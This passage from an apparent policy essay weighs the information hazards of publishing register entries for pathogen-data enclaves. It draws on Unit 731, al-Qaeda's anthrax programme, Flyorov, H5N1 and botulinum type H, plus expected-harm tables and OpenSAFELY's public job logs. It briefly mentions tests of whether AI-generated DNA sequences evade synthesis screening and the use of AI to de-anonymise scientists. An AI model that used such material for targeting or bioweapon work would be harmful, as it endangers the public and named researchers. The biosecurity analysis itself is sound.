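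The entry contains no measurements, sequences or protocols, so it poses almost no data hazard. Readers learn from the title that a specialist thinks T in F is worth studying, which is an attention hazard. They also learn that a model might be able to predict it, which is an idea hazard if few people had thought of that. This matters less for a virologist, who could probably have guessed all of it, than for someone who had never heard of T and now has a term to search for. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because the bioterrorist may lack the money, equipment or practical skill to use it.

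The lay summary and the public benefit statement could be more hazardous than the title. Dr B needs to persuade reviewers that her project is worthwhile, and predicting T is more useful the more damage T can do, so she has a reason to emphasise the danger. She also has to write for the general public. Lewis and colleagues include technical jargon among the mild barriers that keep hazardous findings from people who might misuse them, and a good lay summary removes that barrier. An enclave has more reason to worry about a short, clear explanation of why T is so dangerous than a health custodian, who would welcome one.

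Approval adds a signalling hazard because it shows that people who know the field and the data have reviewed the project and passed it. An access type of BDL-3 also shows that someone has judged that an AI system could learn about traits such as transmissibility or virulence from D. How much a reader can infer from approval depends on what the reviewers check. In Carter and Butchello's framework, even the strictest checks mainly establish whether the user and the project are genuine. If an enclave approves every genuine scientist with a funded project and a supportive employer, approval is weak evidence that the model will work.

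The dataset field shows where valuable data is kept. Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck for biological AI tools, particularly those that deal with pathogens. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous to publish. The contents of D might be such a piece, and although its name is not, a thief could use the name to work out where to look. If the enclave already advertises D in a catalogue, the entry adds only that University A has access to it.

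A single entry contains little that anyone could copy, so the template hazard is small. The hazard would grow if the enclave used the health standard's full specification, which adds a technical summary and links to code, because a reader could then see how a competent team approaches the problem. The approval date is harmless by itself but more informative alongside the dates of other projects.

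### Attention hazards in history

The main hazard in Dr B's entry is therefore that it might draw attention to T. Evidence that attention hazards have caused harm is hard to find, because people who plan attacks rarely explain where they got the idea. Lewis and colleagues offer two historical examples. They say that Western powers inspired Japan's biological weapons programme by publicly renouncing such weapons in the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against their use in war, because this showed Japan that those powers thought the weapons were useful. They also say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They cover both cases in one sentence, citing a history of biological weapons programmes by Seth Carus for Japan and a *New Yorker* article by Lawrence Wright for al-Qaeda.

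Ishii Shiro was the army doctor who led Unit 731, where Japanese researchers experimented on prisoners. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, Ishii reasoned that if the whole world was willing to outlaw these weapons, they could help a country that wanted to expand. The dates are consistent with this, since Tsuchiya, a philosopher at Osaka City University, writes that Ishii began lobbying his superiors for biological warfare research in 1925, the year of the Geneva Protocol.

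But Ishii had other reasons to take an interest in biological weapons. Johnson (2021) notes that Germany had a programme of biological sabotage during the First World War and that France did sophisticated research on biological weapons between the wars, both before Unit 731 existed. Pacific Atrocities Education also reports that Ishii toured Europe from 1928, gathering research on these weapons, and that he argued for bacteria partly because they would cost less than conventional weapons. Tsuchiya dates the Japanese army's medical atrocities from 1932, seven years after the treaty. Ishii was so determined that he might well have got his programme without the treaty, although it may have given him a good argument. If it did, the treaty was mainly a signalling hazard, because Ishii learned from it what other governments thought of the weapons but very little about how to make them.

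The evidence about al-Qaeda is better because it includes a message from one of the programme's founders. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message, which was on a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to produce. The two men started a programme to develop such weapons the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

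The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of a biological agent could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest began earlier or had a different source. The structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) also describes a longstanding ambition and mentions al-Qaeda's contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists.

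These accounts can be reconciled, because the committee and the religious duty concerned weapons of mass destruction in general, whereas al-Zawahiri was writing about chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda probably already wanted a weapon of mass destruction, and Western alarm helped it decide which kind to try. This fits Bostrom's account of attention hazards, in which a hint narrows an attacker's search, but the effect is smaller than Lewis and colleagues imply when they say that American concern prompted the programme.

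Dr B's entry about T in F also should not be treated like Cohen's bag of sugar, because it would reach far fewer people and would not suggest that anything was easy. Al-Zawahiri was responding to repeated public warnings that these weapons were easy to make, some of them perhaps from a cabinet member on national television. However, he was also a diligent reader, and he sent Atif a list of articles to obtain from *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Someone who looks for ideas in immunology journals might well look through a register.

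### Risks to the people named

Bostrom also classifies hazards by the harm they do. An enemy hazard arises when an adversary learns something that makes him stronger. A knowing-too-much hazard arises when a person becomes a target because of what she knows. The name and institution in Dr B's entry create both, because an outsider could try to recruit her, force her to cooperate, steal her login or frighten her.

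Al-Qaeda's programme shows why a list of specialists might be useful to an attacker. Al-Zawahiri told Atif that looking for a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed, and a June 1999 message stressed the need to find qualified people in educational institutions. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who claimed to have visited a high-containment laboratory in Europe but failed to obtain a dangerous strain. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, who had only a bachelor's degree, tried to restart the work in Indonesia after the American invasion, but a microbiologist there refused to help. The Combating Terrorism Center sees these failed attempts to recruit scientists with access to microbial collections as characteristic of the programme.

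A register that linked names to datasets would have given the group more people to approach, but it might not have solved the main problem of finding someone both qualified and willing. The Indonesian microbiologist refused even though he was related to a senior figure in an allied terrorist group. A recruiter who wrote to strangers from a register could expect many more refusals, and some of those strangers would call the police. A register that listed names and workplaces would be more useful to a group planning coercion, which doesn't require a willing scientist.

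Hackers don't need Dr B's cooperation either. In the UK Biobank case, a postgraduate exported data with a colleague's login. An outsider can learn from Dr B's entry that her login opens D, where she works and what she is working on, which is enough to write her a convincing email about her own project. The hardware keys that the BDL proposal requires from BDL-2 upwards would make a stolen password less useful, but they would not stop her from opening a malicious attachment.

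Harassment takes the least effort of all. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists who spoke publicly about the virus received abuse and sometimes death threats. Many had become known through interviews or social media, which they could have avoided, although they should not have had to. If publication in a register were a condition of access, scientists would not have that choice. Most would probably attract less notice than someone on the evening news, so the pandemic shows how bad the harassment can be but not how often a register would lead to it.

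Scientists may worry about officials as well as strangers, because a public register would show their research interests to politicians hostile to their field. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised the fear of funding cuts and intimidation, though a single remark can't show how common that fear is.

A dispute in June 2026 shows what such a grievance can look like. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released material about the locations and funding of US-backed laboratories, and alleged that powerful people had covered up their existence. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, noted that the evidence was four slides, including a grossly inaccurate map and charts based on government budget data and a company's work. It found nothing in them to support the allegations.

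The dispute was about laboratories, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk to individual scientists. It does show that someone can use ordinary funding records to make an accusation. Because the map was wrong, it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, but it could still have put people who worked at the marked places at risk. An accurate public register might have helped, since the laboratories could have used it to correct the map.

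Leaving out Dr B's name, as the minimum health standard allows, may not hide her for long. If University A employs only one person who works on virus family F, a reader can find her on the university's website in a few minutes.

### What a complete list adds

Someone who downloads the whole register as a machine-readable file can learn things that no single entry reveals. Suppose the enclave has approved 200 projects, and that they could cover 20 virus families and 10 traits, which makes 200 possible combinations. If there were one project for each combination, the register would not show which combinations matter. But scientists tend to work on the same problems. If 30 of the 200 projects study the same trait in the same family, the reader has good evidence that specialists consider that combination important. This is much stronger evidence than a single entry, which might reflect only one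 researcher's enthusiasm.

Bostrom warns that when defenders focus better on their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions may become more useful to an adversary. A complete register could reveal such conclusions even if nobody had written them down. An attacker could count the entries and use the counts as a rough ranking of those vulnerabilities.

If the register lists 30 teams predicting T and none working on a treatment for viruses in F, a reader might also infer that no treatment is on the way. This inference is weak, because research on treatments may not need the enclave's data and would then not appear in its register. Application dates may be a better guide. If five laboratories suddenly apply to use D in the same month, there may be an important unpublished result, and a register updated in near real time would reveal this almost at once.

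A long list also helps the defender. A project on T would attract attention in a newspaper but might go unnoticed among 200 others. Publishing the whole register therefore makes a typical entry less conspicuous but the overall pattern easier to see. An enclave that checks its entries one at a time could miss a harmful pattern among entries that are each harmless.

Readers can also combine the register with other sources. Lewis and colleagues observe that a piece of information is less hazardous when many of the related pieces are still unknown. The entry supplies Dr B's topic, dataset and institution. Her staff page may describe her methods, a grant database may show her budget and collaborators, and a conference programme may show where she will be next month. Compiling all this for 200 projects would once have required a patient analyst with some knowledge of the field. An AI system that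 can search the web and read documents can now do much of this work. If the register includes persistent researcher identifiers, as the full specification recommends, the matching is even easier, because these identifiers are designed to connect a person's work across databases.

AI systems can link only records that exist, and they will sometimes link the wrong ones because two scientists share a name or a staff page is years out of date. An attacker may be able to tolerate such errors, but they could endanger a person whom a mob mistakes for Dr B. In most cases, linking is also likely to reveal more about people than about viruses. It can connect an unnamed project to a scientist's name, office and colleagues much more easily than it can turn 200 project titles into a usable method. The ease of linking is therefore a stronger reason to worry about harassment, theft and recruitment than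 about the register's scientific content.

### Vaccines, model evaluations and refusals

Some projects are harder to classify than Dr B's. Even vaccine development uses tools that someone could misuse, according to Carter and Butchello. A model that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads, can guide vaccine design but could also help someone design a more harmful variant. A project's good purpose therefore doesn't determine what a reader could learn from its register entry. If Dr B wants to extend the shelf life of vaccine V, an attacker learns almost nothing from the entry. If she wants to find out why V fails against some strains of F, he learns that V has a weakness and that the enclave holds data about it. Both projects deserve approval, but only the second poses much of an information hazard.

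In other cases the entry is harmless because nobody has yet discovered the hazard. Lewis and colleagues describe Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations and reported in 2001 that a mousepox virus they had altered killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone might do something similar with smallpox. A register entry at the start of the project would have been about pest control. Other scientists at the same institution thought the researchers could have predicted the result, but register staff cannot count on anyone to do so in time. The hazard would have appeared later, in the results field or the published paper.

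An evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities looks for hazards. Suppose Dr C registers a project to test whether model M can help with harmful task K. Before she has any results, readers of the entry learn that she thinks M might be able to help. That is an attention hazard, and possibly an idea hazard if K is unfamiliar. Her results could be more hazardous. If M succeeds, they show that K is possible and which tool to use. If M fails, they are mostly reassuring, though an attacker may also learn not to waste time on M.

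One of Carter and Butchello's case studies is a related defensive project, in which a small international organisation tests whether AI-generated sequences can get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. It wants to share its tool and data so that others can improve the software, but its records of what the software caught and missed are an information hazard. The fact that it runs such tests is much less sensitive than the results.

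Dr C could fill in her results field only if M fails. But if the enclave did this every time, an empty field would come to mean that the model had succeeded. Fields also stay empty for ordinary reasons, so a reader would be unsure at first, but after a year or two he could make a good guess at whether a model had succeeded.

If an enclave refuses a project because it is too dangerous, the refusal is a stronger signal than an approval would be, even though the research may never take place. It means that experts examined the idea and concluded that even a vetted scientist in a secure environment should not pursue it. Publishing the project's title would reveal that judgement to everyone. Publishing the applicant's name could also damage her reputation, even if she had proposed the project in good faith and accepted the decision.

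If an enclave published as little about its refusals as UK LLC does, a reader couldn't tell a dangerous project from one with weak science or a badly completed form. Publishing the reasons, as HDR UK's Transparency Standards recommend, would be fairer to applicants but would also let readers see which projects the enclave considered dangerous. Withholding the reason only for those projects would not help much, because they would be the only refusals without one. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

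## The argument for withholding entries, premise by premise

An enclave can give something away by hiding an entry, but it can also do so by publishing one. The case for keeping an entry such as Dr B's private rests on four premises:

1. A malicious reader would learn something from the entry that he could not easily find elsewhere.
2. Some reader of this kind could act on what he learned.
3. Withholding the entry would keep the information from him.
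4. The harm avoided would be greater than what everyone else loses.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Withholding a topic protects nobody if newspapers have already reported it, or if no reader could do anything with the information. The premises may hold for some projects and not others, so they are more useful for deciding which entries to withhold than whether to keep a register.

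### What is already public

If Dr B has already described her project on her university's website, a register entry about it adds little danger. A publication's marginal hazard is the risk it adds to what a malicious reader could already find elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues apply much the same test, and would rate information as highly risky only if it gave someone a significant capacity to do harm beyond what is already widely available.

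Academics who study pathogens routinely disclose a lot about their work. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, has a searchable public database that lists the titles, abstracts, lead investigators and institutions of the projects it funds. Conference programmes often contain summaries of unfinished work, and many biologists post drafts of their papers, called preprints, before a journal has reviewed them.

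In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how much of the most contested research reaches the open literature. They looked for experiments that make a pathogen better at causing disease (gain of function) or worse at it (loss of function). Using machine learning and expert review, they found about 7,000 papers reporting such experiments from 2000 to mid-2022, roughly 300 a year, in PubMed, a free index of biomedical research. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of the papers.

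Anyone who wants to know which laboratories alter pathogens can already start from thousands of papers that list their authors' names and workplaces. A register of 200 projects would add almost nothing to the volume of this information.

An attacker could still learn something from the register because of its timing and selection. Dr B's entry would appear long before her paper. Most of the 7,000 papers would also be a poor guide for an attacker. More of them involve loss-of-function work than gain-of-function work, about a quarter concern vaccine development, and Schuerger and colleagues needed both software and specialists to pick them out of PubMed. An enclave's staff would already have sorted more strictly. Every project on their list would involve data that somebody had judged too dangerous to release, so a reader would get a short list of sensitive topics.

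How much an attacker gains from this depends partly on who funds the research. Carter and Butchello want developers to ask for grant documents before handing over the riskiest models, so an academic's grant would often be in the funder's database before she appeared in the register. An attacker who had seen that record would learn from the register only that her work was sensitive and which dataset she was using. A company's project may have no public grant and never lead to a paper. Since the BDL rules would also cover private scientists, the register might be the only place where an outsider could learn of it. The claim that an entry reveals something new is therefore much stronger for companies than for publicly funded academics.

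### Which readers could use it

Whether a hint is dangerous depends on who is likely to misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that scientists can share easily discovered ideas widely if the only plausible attackers are a few highly sophisticated groups. Legitimate researchers may benefit, and the attackers probably know the ideas already or will soon work them out. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easy idea can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it.

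This seems to favour withholding Dr B's entry, but an unsophisticated reader who needed the register to learn about T would probably lack the money, equipment and laboratory skill to use it. Scientists learn much of that skill by practice and seldom write it down. Lewis and colleagues think this tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse.

The argument therefore holds only if some reader is skilled enough to act on the idea but hasn't had it himself. He might be a competent biologist from another field, or belong to a group that has recruited one. Nobody has counted such people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that at least 30,000 people already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody yet knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if released.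 In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he predicts that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information they need to cause a pandemic single-handedly.

On this view, many people already have the technique but lack a target. Pointing them to one could then be more dangerous than teaching a method, which is a good reason to take attention hazards seriously.

Esvelt's worry is a strong reason to guard the results that come out of the enclave, but a weaker reason to hide Dr B's entry. Nearly all of his 30,000 people have no wish to hurt anyone, and the risk depends on how many do. The information he fears most is also far more specific than a project title. Someone who reads that Dr B is studying T in F still hasn't learned of a particular virus that would cause a pandemic, although her results might bring him closer to one.

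An enclave should also consider how the risk might change. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous if it depends on a technique that is about to get much cheaper. According to an interview with Esvelt (MIT News, 2018), scientists used about $100,000 of mail-order DNA in 2016 to reconstruct horsepox, a virus that is harmless to humans. An entry that hardly anyone could use today might be usable by more people in ten years, and by then the enclave could not recall the copies.

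### What a gap gives away

An enclave can withhold an entry and still reveal that it has something to hide. The best-known example is from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (or Flerov) and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. After Germany invaded the following year, most Soviet physicists moved to war work, and Flyorov trained as an aircraft engineer. He thought the country should resume nuclear research but could not persuade colleagues or officials.

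According to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov became even more determined when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

It is less clear that the letter had any effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Soviet spies had also obtained better evidence than Flyorov had. Holloway explains in the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb had reached Moscow by October 1941. Officials did nothing with it at first, because the German army was approaching the capital and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin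 ordered a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work had arrived. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) credits both the scientists who called for the work and the spies who supported their case.

Flyorov's story is therefore good evidence that an expert can learn from a gap, but poor evidence that a gap gave the Soviet Union the bomb. He could draw his conclusion only because he knew the field and because the journals had published such papers before they stopped. A virologist could likewise notice a gap if an enclave had listed projects on F for three years and then stopped, but not if it had never listed them.

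Flyorov also learned much less from silence than he would have from a paper. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, published a paper on calculating the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction. He later recalled wondering whether he should have published it. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists used the paper for their own calculation and stressed how important it had been. Soviet scientists could learn from the gap in the journals that a project existed, but they learned some of the physics from Peierls's paper.

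A gap in a register could be more precise than the one Flyorov noticed, because a reader could compare the register with other lists. Suppose grant databases list 200 projects that mention the enclave, but its register includes only 190 of them. The reader has a list of ten projects that the enclave probably considers too dangerous to publish, which may be more useful to him than the complete register. If 150 are missing, he learns little about any one of them. An enclave can hide a few hazardous entries well only if it also hides many harmless ones, or if the projects leave no trace elsewhere. Even a placeholder entry, which shows that a project exists but withholds its subject, can point to a grant record with the same date and institution.

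Timing also matters. The 2011–12 dispute over H5N1 influenza began after the information was out. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that is often deadly in people but does not spread easily between them. As Lewis and colleagues recount, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had made it contagious in laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. After both submitted papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended against publishing them.

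Influenza researchers paused such work, the Dutch government tried to use export controls, and the World Health Organization joined a round of high-level meetings. The board later changed its mind, and journals published both papers in 2012. By then, people outside virology had heard that scientists could make this virus more contagious. Lewis and colleagues warn that such a public row can show attackers which approaches most alarm experts, and can reward anyone who wants notoriety. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, similarly complains that after scientists published their horsepox methods, journalists spelled out the implications and spread the hazard efficiently.

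Neither case shows that early secrecy fails. An enclave that decided to withhold an entry before publishing anything would avoid most of the attention that the H5N1 papers got. Removing an entry after journalists had noticed it would be much closer to what happened in 2012. But an early decision has to be made when reviewers know least about the project, and Schuerger and colleagues note that researchers cannot always predict whether an experiment will make a pathogen more or less virulent.

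Withholding probably works best against a reader with no spies and no contacts in the field. Britain's secrecy did not stop an intelligence service with an agent in London. A lone attacker who had never heard of T would have no reason to look for a gap and would lack the expertise to interpret one. He is also the kind of reader most likely to need the hint, so in his case the argument for withholding is stronger than Flyorov's story suggests.

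### What secrecy costs

Even if an enclave can hide an entry, hiding it may do more harm than good. In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, found while investigating a case of infant botulism. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not stop it, so they called it type H and withheld its genetic sequence. *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its requirement to put the sequence in a public database. Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps* reported that the journal planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin.

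The California team also did not share the bacterial strain, so other laboratories could not check the claim. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, told KNKX (2014) that he had repeatedly asked for the sequence. He said Stephen Arnon, one of the discoverers, told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the strain, according to NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014).

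CDC scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin later tested the toxin in mice and nerve cells and found that an antitoxin already in the national stockpile blocked it. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, CIDRAP, that the California researchers might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

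The discoverers had reason for concern. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), which two of the original discoverers co-wrote, still called for better antitoxins. But the journal had justified secrecy on the grounds that no antitoxin existed, which was wrong. Other laboratories could have found the mistake much sooner if they had been able to look for it.

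Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board that had reviewed the H5N1 papers, thought the authorities had handled some of this well. According to CIDRAP's summary of his commentary, the journal had warned people about the danger without enabling anyone to exploit it, and vetted laboratories had eventually received the strain. But he thought the laboratories should have received it sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the discoverers could have shared the sequence under a confidential agreement. Instead, other scientists had to work out the sequence again. Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that a sunset clause could force its release after a time. The California department replied that it had chosen to proceed carefully because there had been no immediate threat.

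An enclave could avoid part of this problem, because its approved users could share the kind of data that the California team kept to itself. But hiding a register entry would be worse than hiding the sequence in another respect. Rummel had read about the toxin and knew what to ask for, whereas if an enclave conceals a project's existence, outside scientists do not know there is a claim to check.

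They may also repeat the work, including its dangerous parts. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox result partly because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Opponents thought warning careful scientists was not worth the help that publication might give malicious ones.

Third, withholding entries can create suspicion between states. Flyorov took silence as a sign of a weapons project, and he was right. A foreign official who saw that an American enclave was hiding most of its work on potential pandemic viruses could draw the same conclusion about an entirely defensive programme. States already exchange declarations about biological research under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to prevent this kind of mistake. A public register would not reassure everyone, since a government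 would be unlikely to list an illegal weapons project, but a long list of ordinary projects with named universities would make the innocent explanation easier to believe.

### Esvelt's two positions

The same scientist can reasonably want more openness in one field and less in another. In a 2018 article, Esvelt criticises the "closeted research model", under which scientists keep their plans to themselves. He proposes that researchers in a few fields try preregistration, where they record an experiment before starting it, and advisory peer review, where other scientists comment on the plan in time to change it.

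Gene drive research is his leading candidate. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population as its members breed, so one laboratory could alter a species over a large area without asking the people who live there. If the laboratory publishes its plan early, those people can object and other scientists can point out mistakes before anyone releases anything.

Esvelt is much more cautious about viruses that could cause a pandemic than about gene drives. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* he wants to delay the development and misuse of pandemic-class agents while governments build better defences. The difference makes sense if the main danger of gene drives is that well-meaning scientists will release one unwisely, and the main danger of pandemic research is deliberate misuse of the findings. Openness helps people catch a well-meaning scientist's mistake, but it could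 also help a malicious reader find a weapon.

Esvelt's proposals for the two fields overlap, however. The 2018 article also recommends early peer review for synthetic mammalian virology, which involves building or altering viruses that infect mammals. In his interview with MIT News, he suggested that universities could begin by reviewing experiments in both fields internally, and offered to take part as a scientist who worked in both.

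Supporters of public registers tend to combine two benefits, correcting scientific mistakes and questioning whether the research should be done at all. Dr B's critics need to see her plan early, but not all of them need it to be public. For an internal review, the enclave could show the plan to virologists with no connection to her team, who might catch most of the scientific mistakes that a public reader could. They would be less likely to object that the whole line of research was a bad idea, because people who have spent their careers in a field seldom think so.

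### A model of the marginal hazard

An enclave can put the four premises together in a simple calculation. For any one entry:

**Added expected harm = malicious readers reached only through the register × chance that the entry changes what each one does × chance of success × harm if he succeeds**

The number of readers depends on what is already public. The next two terms depend on whether those readers could use the information. The product of the terms is the most harm that withholding the entry could prevent. The chance of success should be measured relative to what the reader would otherwise have done, because someone who abandons an easier plan to work on T may end up doing less harm.

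The table compares a company project that appears nowhere else with an academic project already described in a grant database. All the numbers are invented. A value of 0.5 readers means an average of one such reader for every two entries.

| Term | Company project | Grant-funded project |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious readers reached only through the register | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the entry changes what each one does | 2% | 2% |
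| Chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if he succeeds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Added expected deaths** | **1** | **0.02** |

Publishing the company's entry adds one expected death, but it might also save lives. Suppose that one project in 100 is more reckless than its reviewers realised, that a public reader notices and gets one in 100 of those projects stopped, and that one in 1,000 of the stopped projects would otherwise have caused the same catastrophe. Multiplying the three chances gives a one in 10 million chance that publishing an entry prevents the catastrophe, which saves 0.1 lives on average.

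On these numbers, the enclave should withhold the company's entry, because publishing it would cause ten times as many deaths as it would prevent. It should publish the academic's entry, because that would prevent five times as many deaths as it would cause. A critic could also find the academic's project in the grant database, so the register's share of the benefit might be smaller than 0.1. The benefit would probably shrink less than the hazard, though, because a critic needs to know that the enclave approved the project, while an attacker needs only the topic.

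The answer differed between the two projects because the number of readers reached only through the register differed. A catastrophe 100 times worse would not have changed either answer, because the deaths caused and the deaths prevented would both rise a hundredfold. People who argue for secrecy often start with how terrible a pandemic would be, which is also a reason to want someone to notice a reckless project. The size of the harm matters more when the enclave compares it with problems that do not grow with it, such as duplicated work or unfair treatment of applicants, because these count for less as the catastrophe gets worse.

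The result also depends on the chance that a public reader catches a reckless project. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in 100, the benefit of publishing the company's entry would equal the expected harm. The record of health registers gives little reason to expect a chance that high, and fewer readers would recognise a bad project in virology. However, hiding the entry may not prevent the whole expected death, because somebody might notice the gap.

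Nobody can estimate the chance of success or the number of deaths to within a factor of ten, and estimates of the chance that an entry changes someone's plans are not much better. But before deciding whether to withhold an entry, the enclave's staff can spend an hour checking what is already public about the project in grant databases, preprints, conference programmes and the applicant's web pages.

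## Publishing analysis code and job logs

A register entry shows what a scientist has permission to do. Some TREs also publish her analysis code and a job log of every run, which show what she did. OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford built for English patient records, has taken this furthest. The BDL proposal leaves open whether an enclave should do the same, but an enclave that did would publish far more about Dr B's project than a title and a lay summary.

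### How OpenSAFELY works

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people with asthma had fewer check-ups during the pandemic. She applies to NHS England, which decides who may use the service. NHS England used to accept only COVID-19 projects, but the Bennett Institute's *You can apply to do non-COVID research from today* (2026) invited applications on other subjects from February.

If NHS England approves the project, the researcher writes a query that defines the patients and the facts she needs. She cannot see real records while she does this, so OpenSAFELY gives her dummy data, a table of randomly generated patients with the same structure as the real one. She uses it to write and test her analysis on her own computer, in an ordinary statistical language such as R.

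When the code works on the dummy data, she submits it. OpenSAFELY fetches it from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and runs it inside the data centre of a company that already holds family doctors' patient records. The Bennett Institute's *The Past, Present and Future of OpenSAFELY* (2025) calls this running code "at arm's length". She sees only the resulting tables and graphs, inside a secure environment. At least two trained checkers must approve any that she wants to take out.

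In most trusted research environments (TREs), researchers work directly with records that have codes in place of names. OpenSAFELY treats these records as if they could still identify people, because someone could find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching them for facts that are already public.

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026). TPP, one of the two companies whose data centres run the software, had received 23,754 job requests by late March, each of which can contain several jobs. As of January 2026, the other company, Optum, had closed its data to researchers while it negotiated funding with NHS England.

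OpenSAFELY's public *Logs* list the project, the name of the person who made each request, the time it started and whether it succeeded. A further page gives the technical details. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for one Bennett Institute analysis shows that a named researcher ran five actions in about an hour and a half, mostly to count patients and medical practices by year. It also identifies the exact version of the code and the output files the researcher could view.

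The code itself may become public later than the log.

| Item | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Project | When it starts |
| Job request, with the requester's name | When the researcher asks to run the code |
| Code, by default | From the start |
| Code that a researcher has asked to keep private | When she shares her results |
| Private code from an unfinished project | Usually when the project stops, and within 12 months of the first run on patient data |

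OpenSAFELY's *GitHub repositories* guidance lets researchers ask to keep a repository private for another 12 months after the last deadline, and its *Data access policy* commits OpenSAFELY to logging operations "in public wherever possible". Researchers wanted some of this flexibility so that they could draft their work in private. OpenSAFELY's claim that every line of code that runs is public is therefore true only after a delay, which can exceed a year.

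### Comparing what was approved with what ran

A patient might learn from a list of projects that NHS England has allowed a team to study referrals to neurosurgeons. She could also find out from the code which patients the team selected and which of their diagnoses it used. If the team had extracted the patients' psychiatric histories for no obvious reason, she could ask why. OpenSAFELY has published a complete log of past job requests since 2023, and its *Platform news* (2024) announced links that show how a project's code changed from one run to the next. Readers can use these to check whether a project departed from its stated purpose after approval.

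This improves on a register, but it works only if somebody checks the records. The Bennett Institute's *Understanding ehrQL feature usage in OpenSAFELY for health research* (2025) surveys the code in OpenSAFELY's repositories, the folders in which projects keep their files. It covers which features of the query language appeared in the code, but leaves linking them to the log for future work. The platform's own institute had not yet joined the two records for that purpose, so few patients are likely to have done so. OpenSAFELY's detailed account of its public logs gives no example of an outsider catching a mismatch. The log would not expose a borrowed login either, because the job would appear under the account holder's name.

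The British Medical Association, the Royal College of General Practitioners and medConfidential all support OpenSAFELY, though they had objected to earlier national schemes for analysing family doctors' records. Openness probably helped persuade them, but OpenSAFELY's researchers also never handle the records, so it is hard to say how much of the support is due to the public log.

### The scientific case for open code

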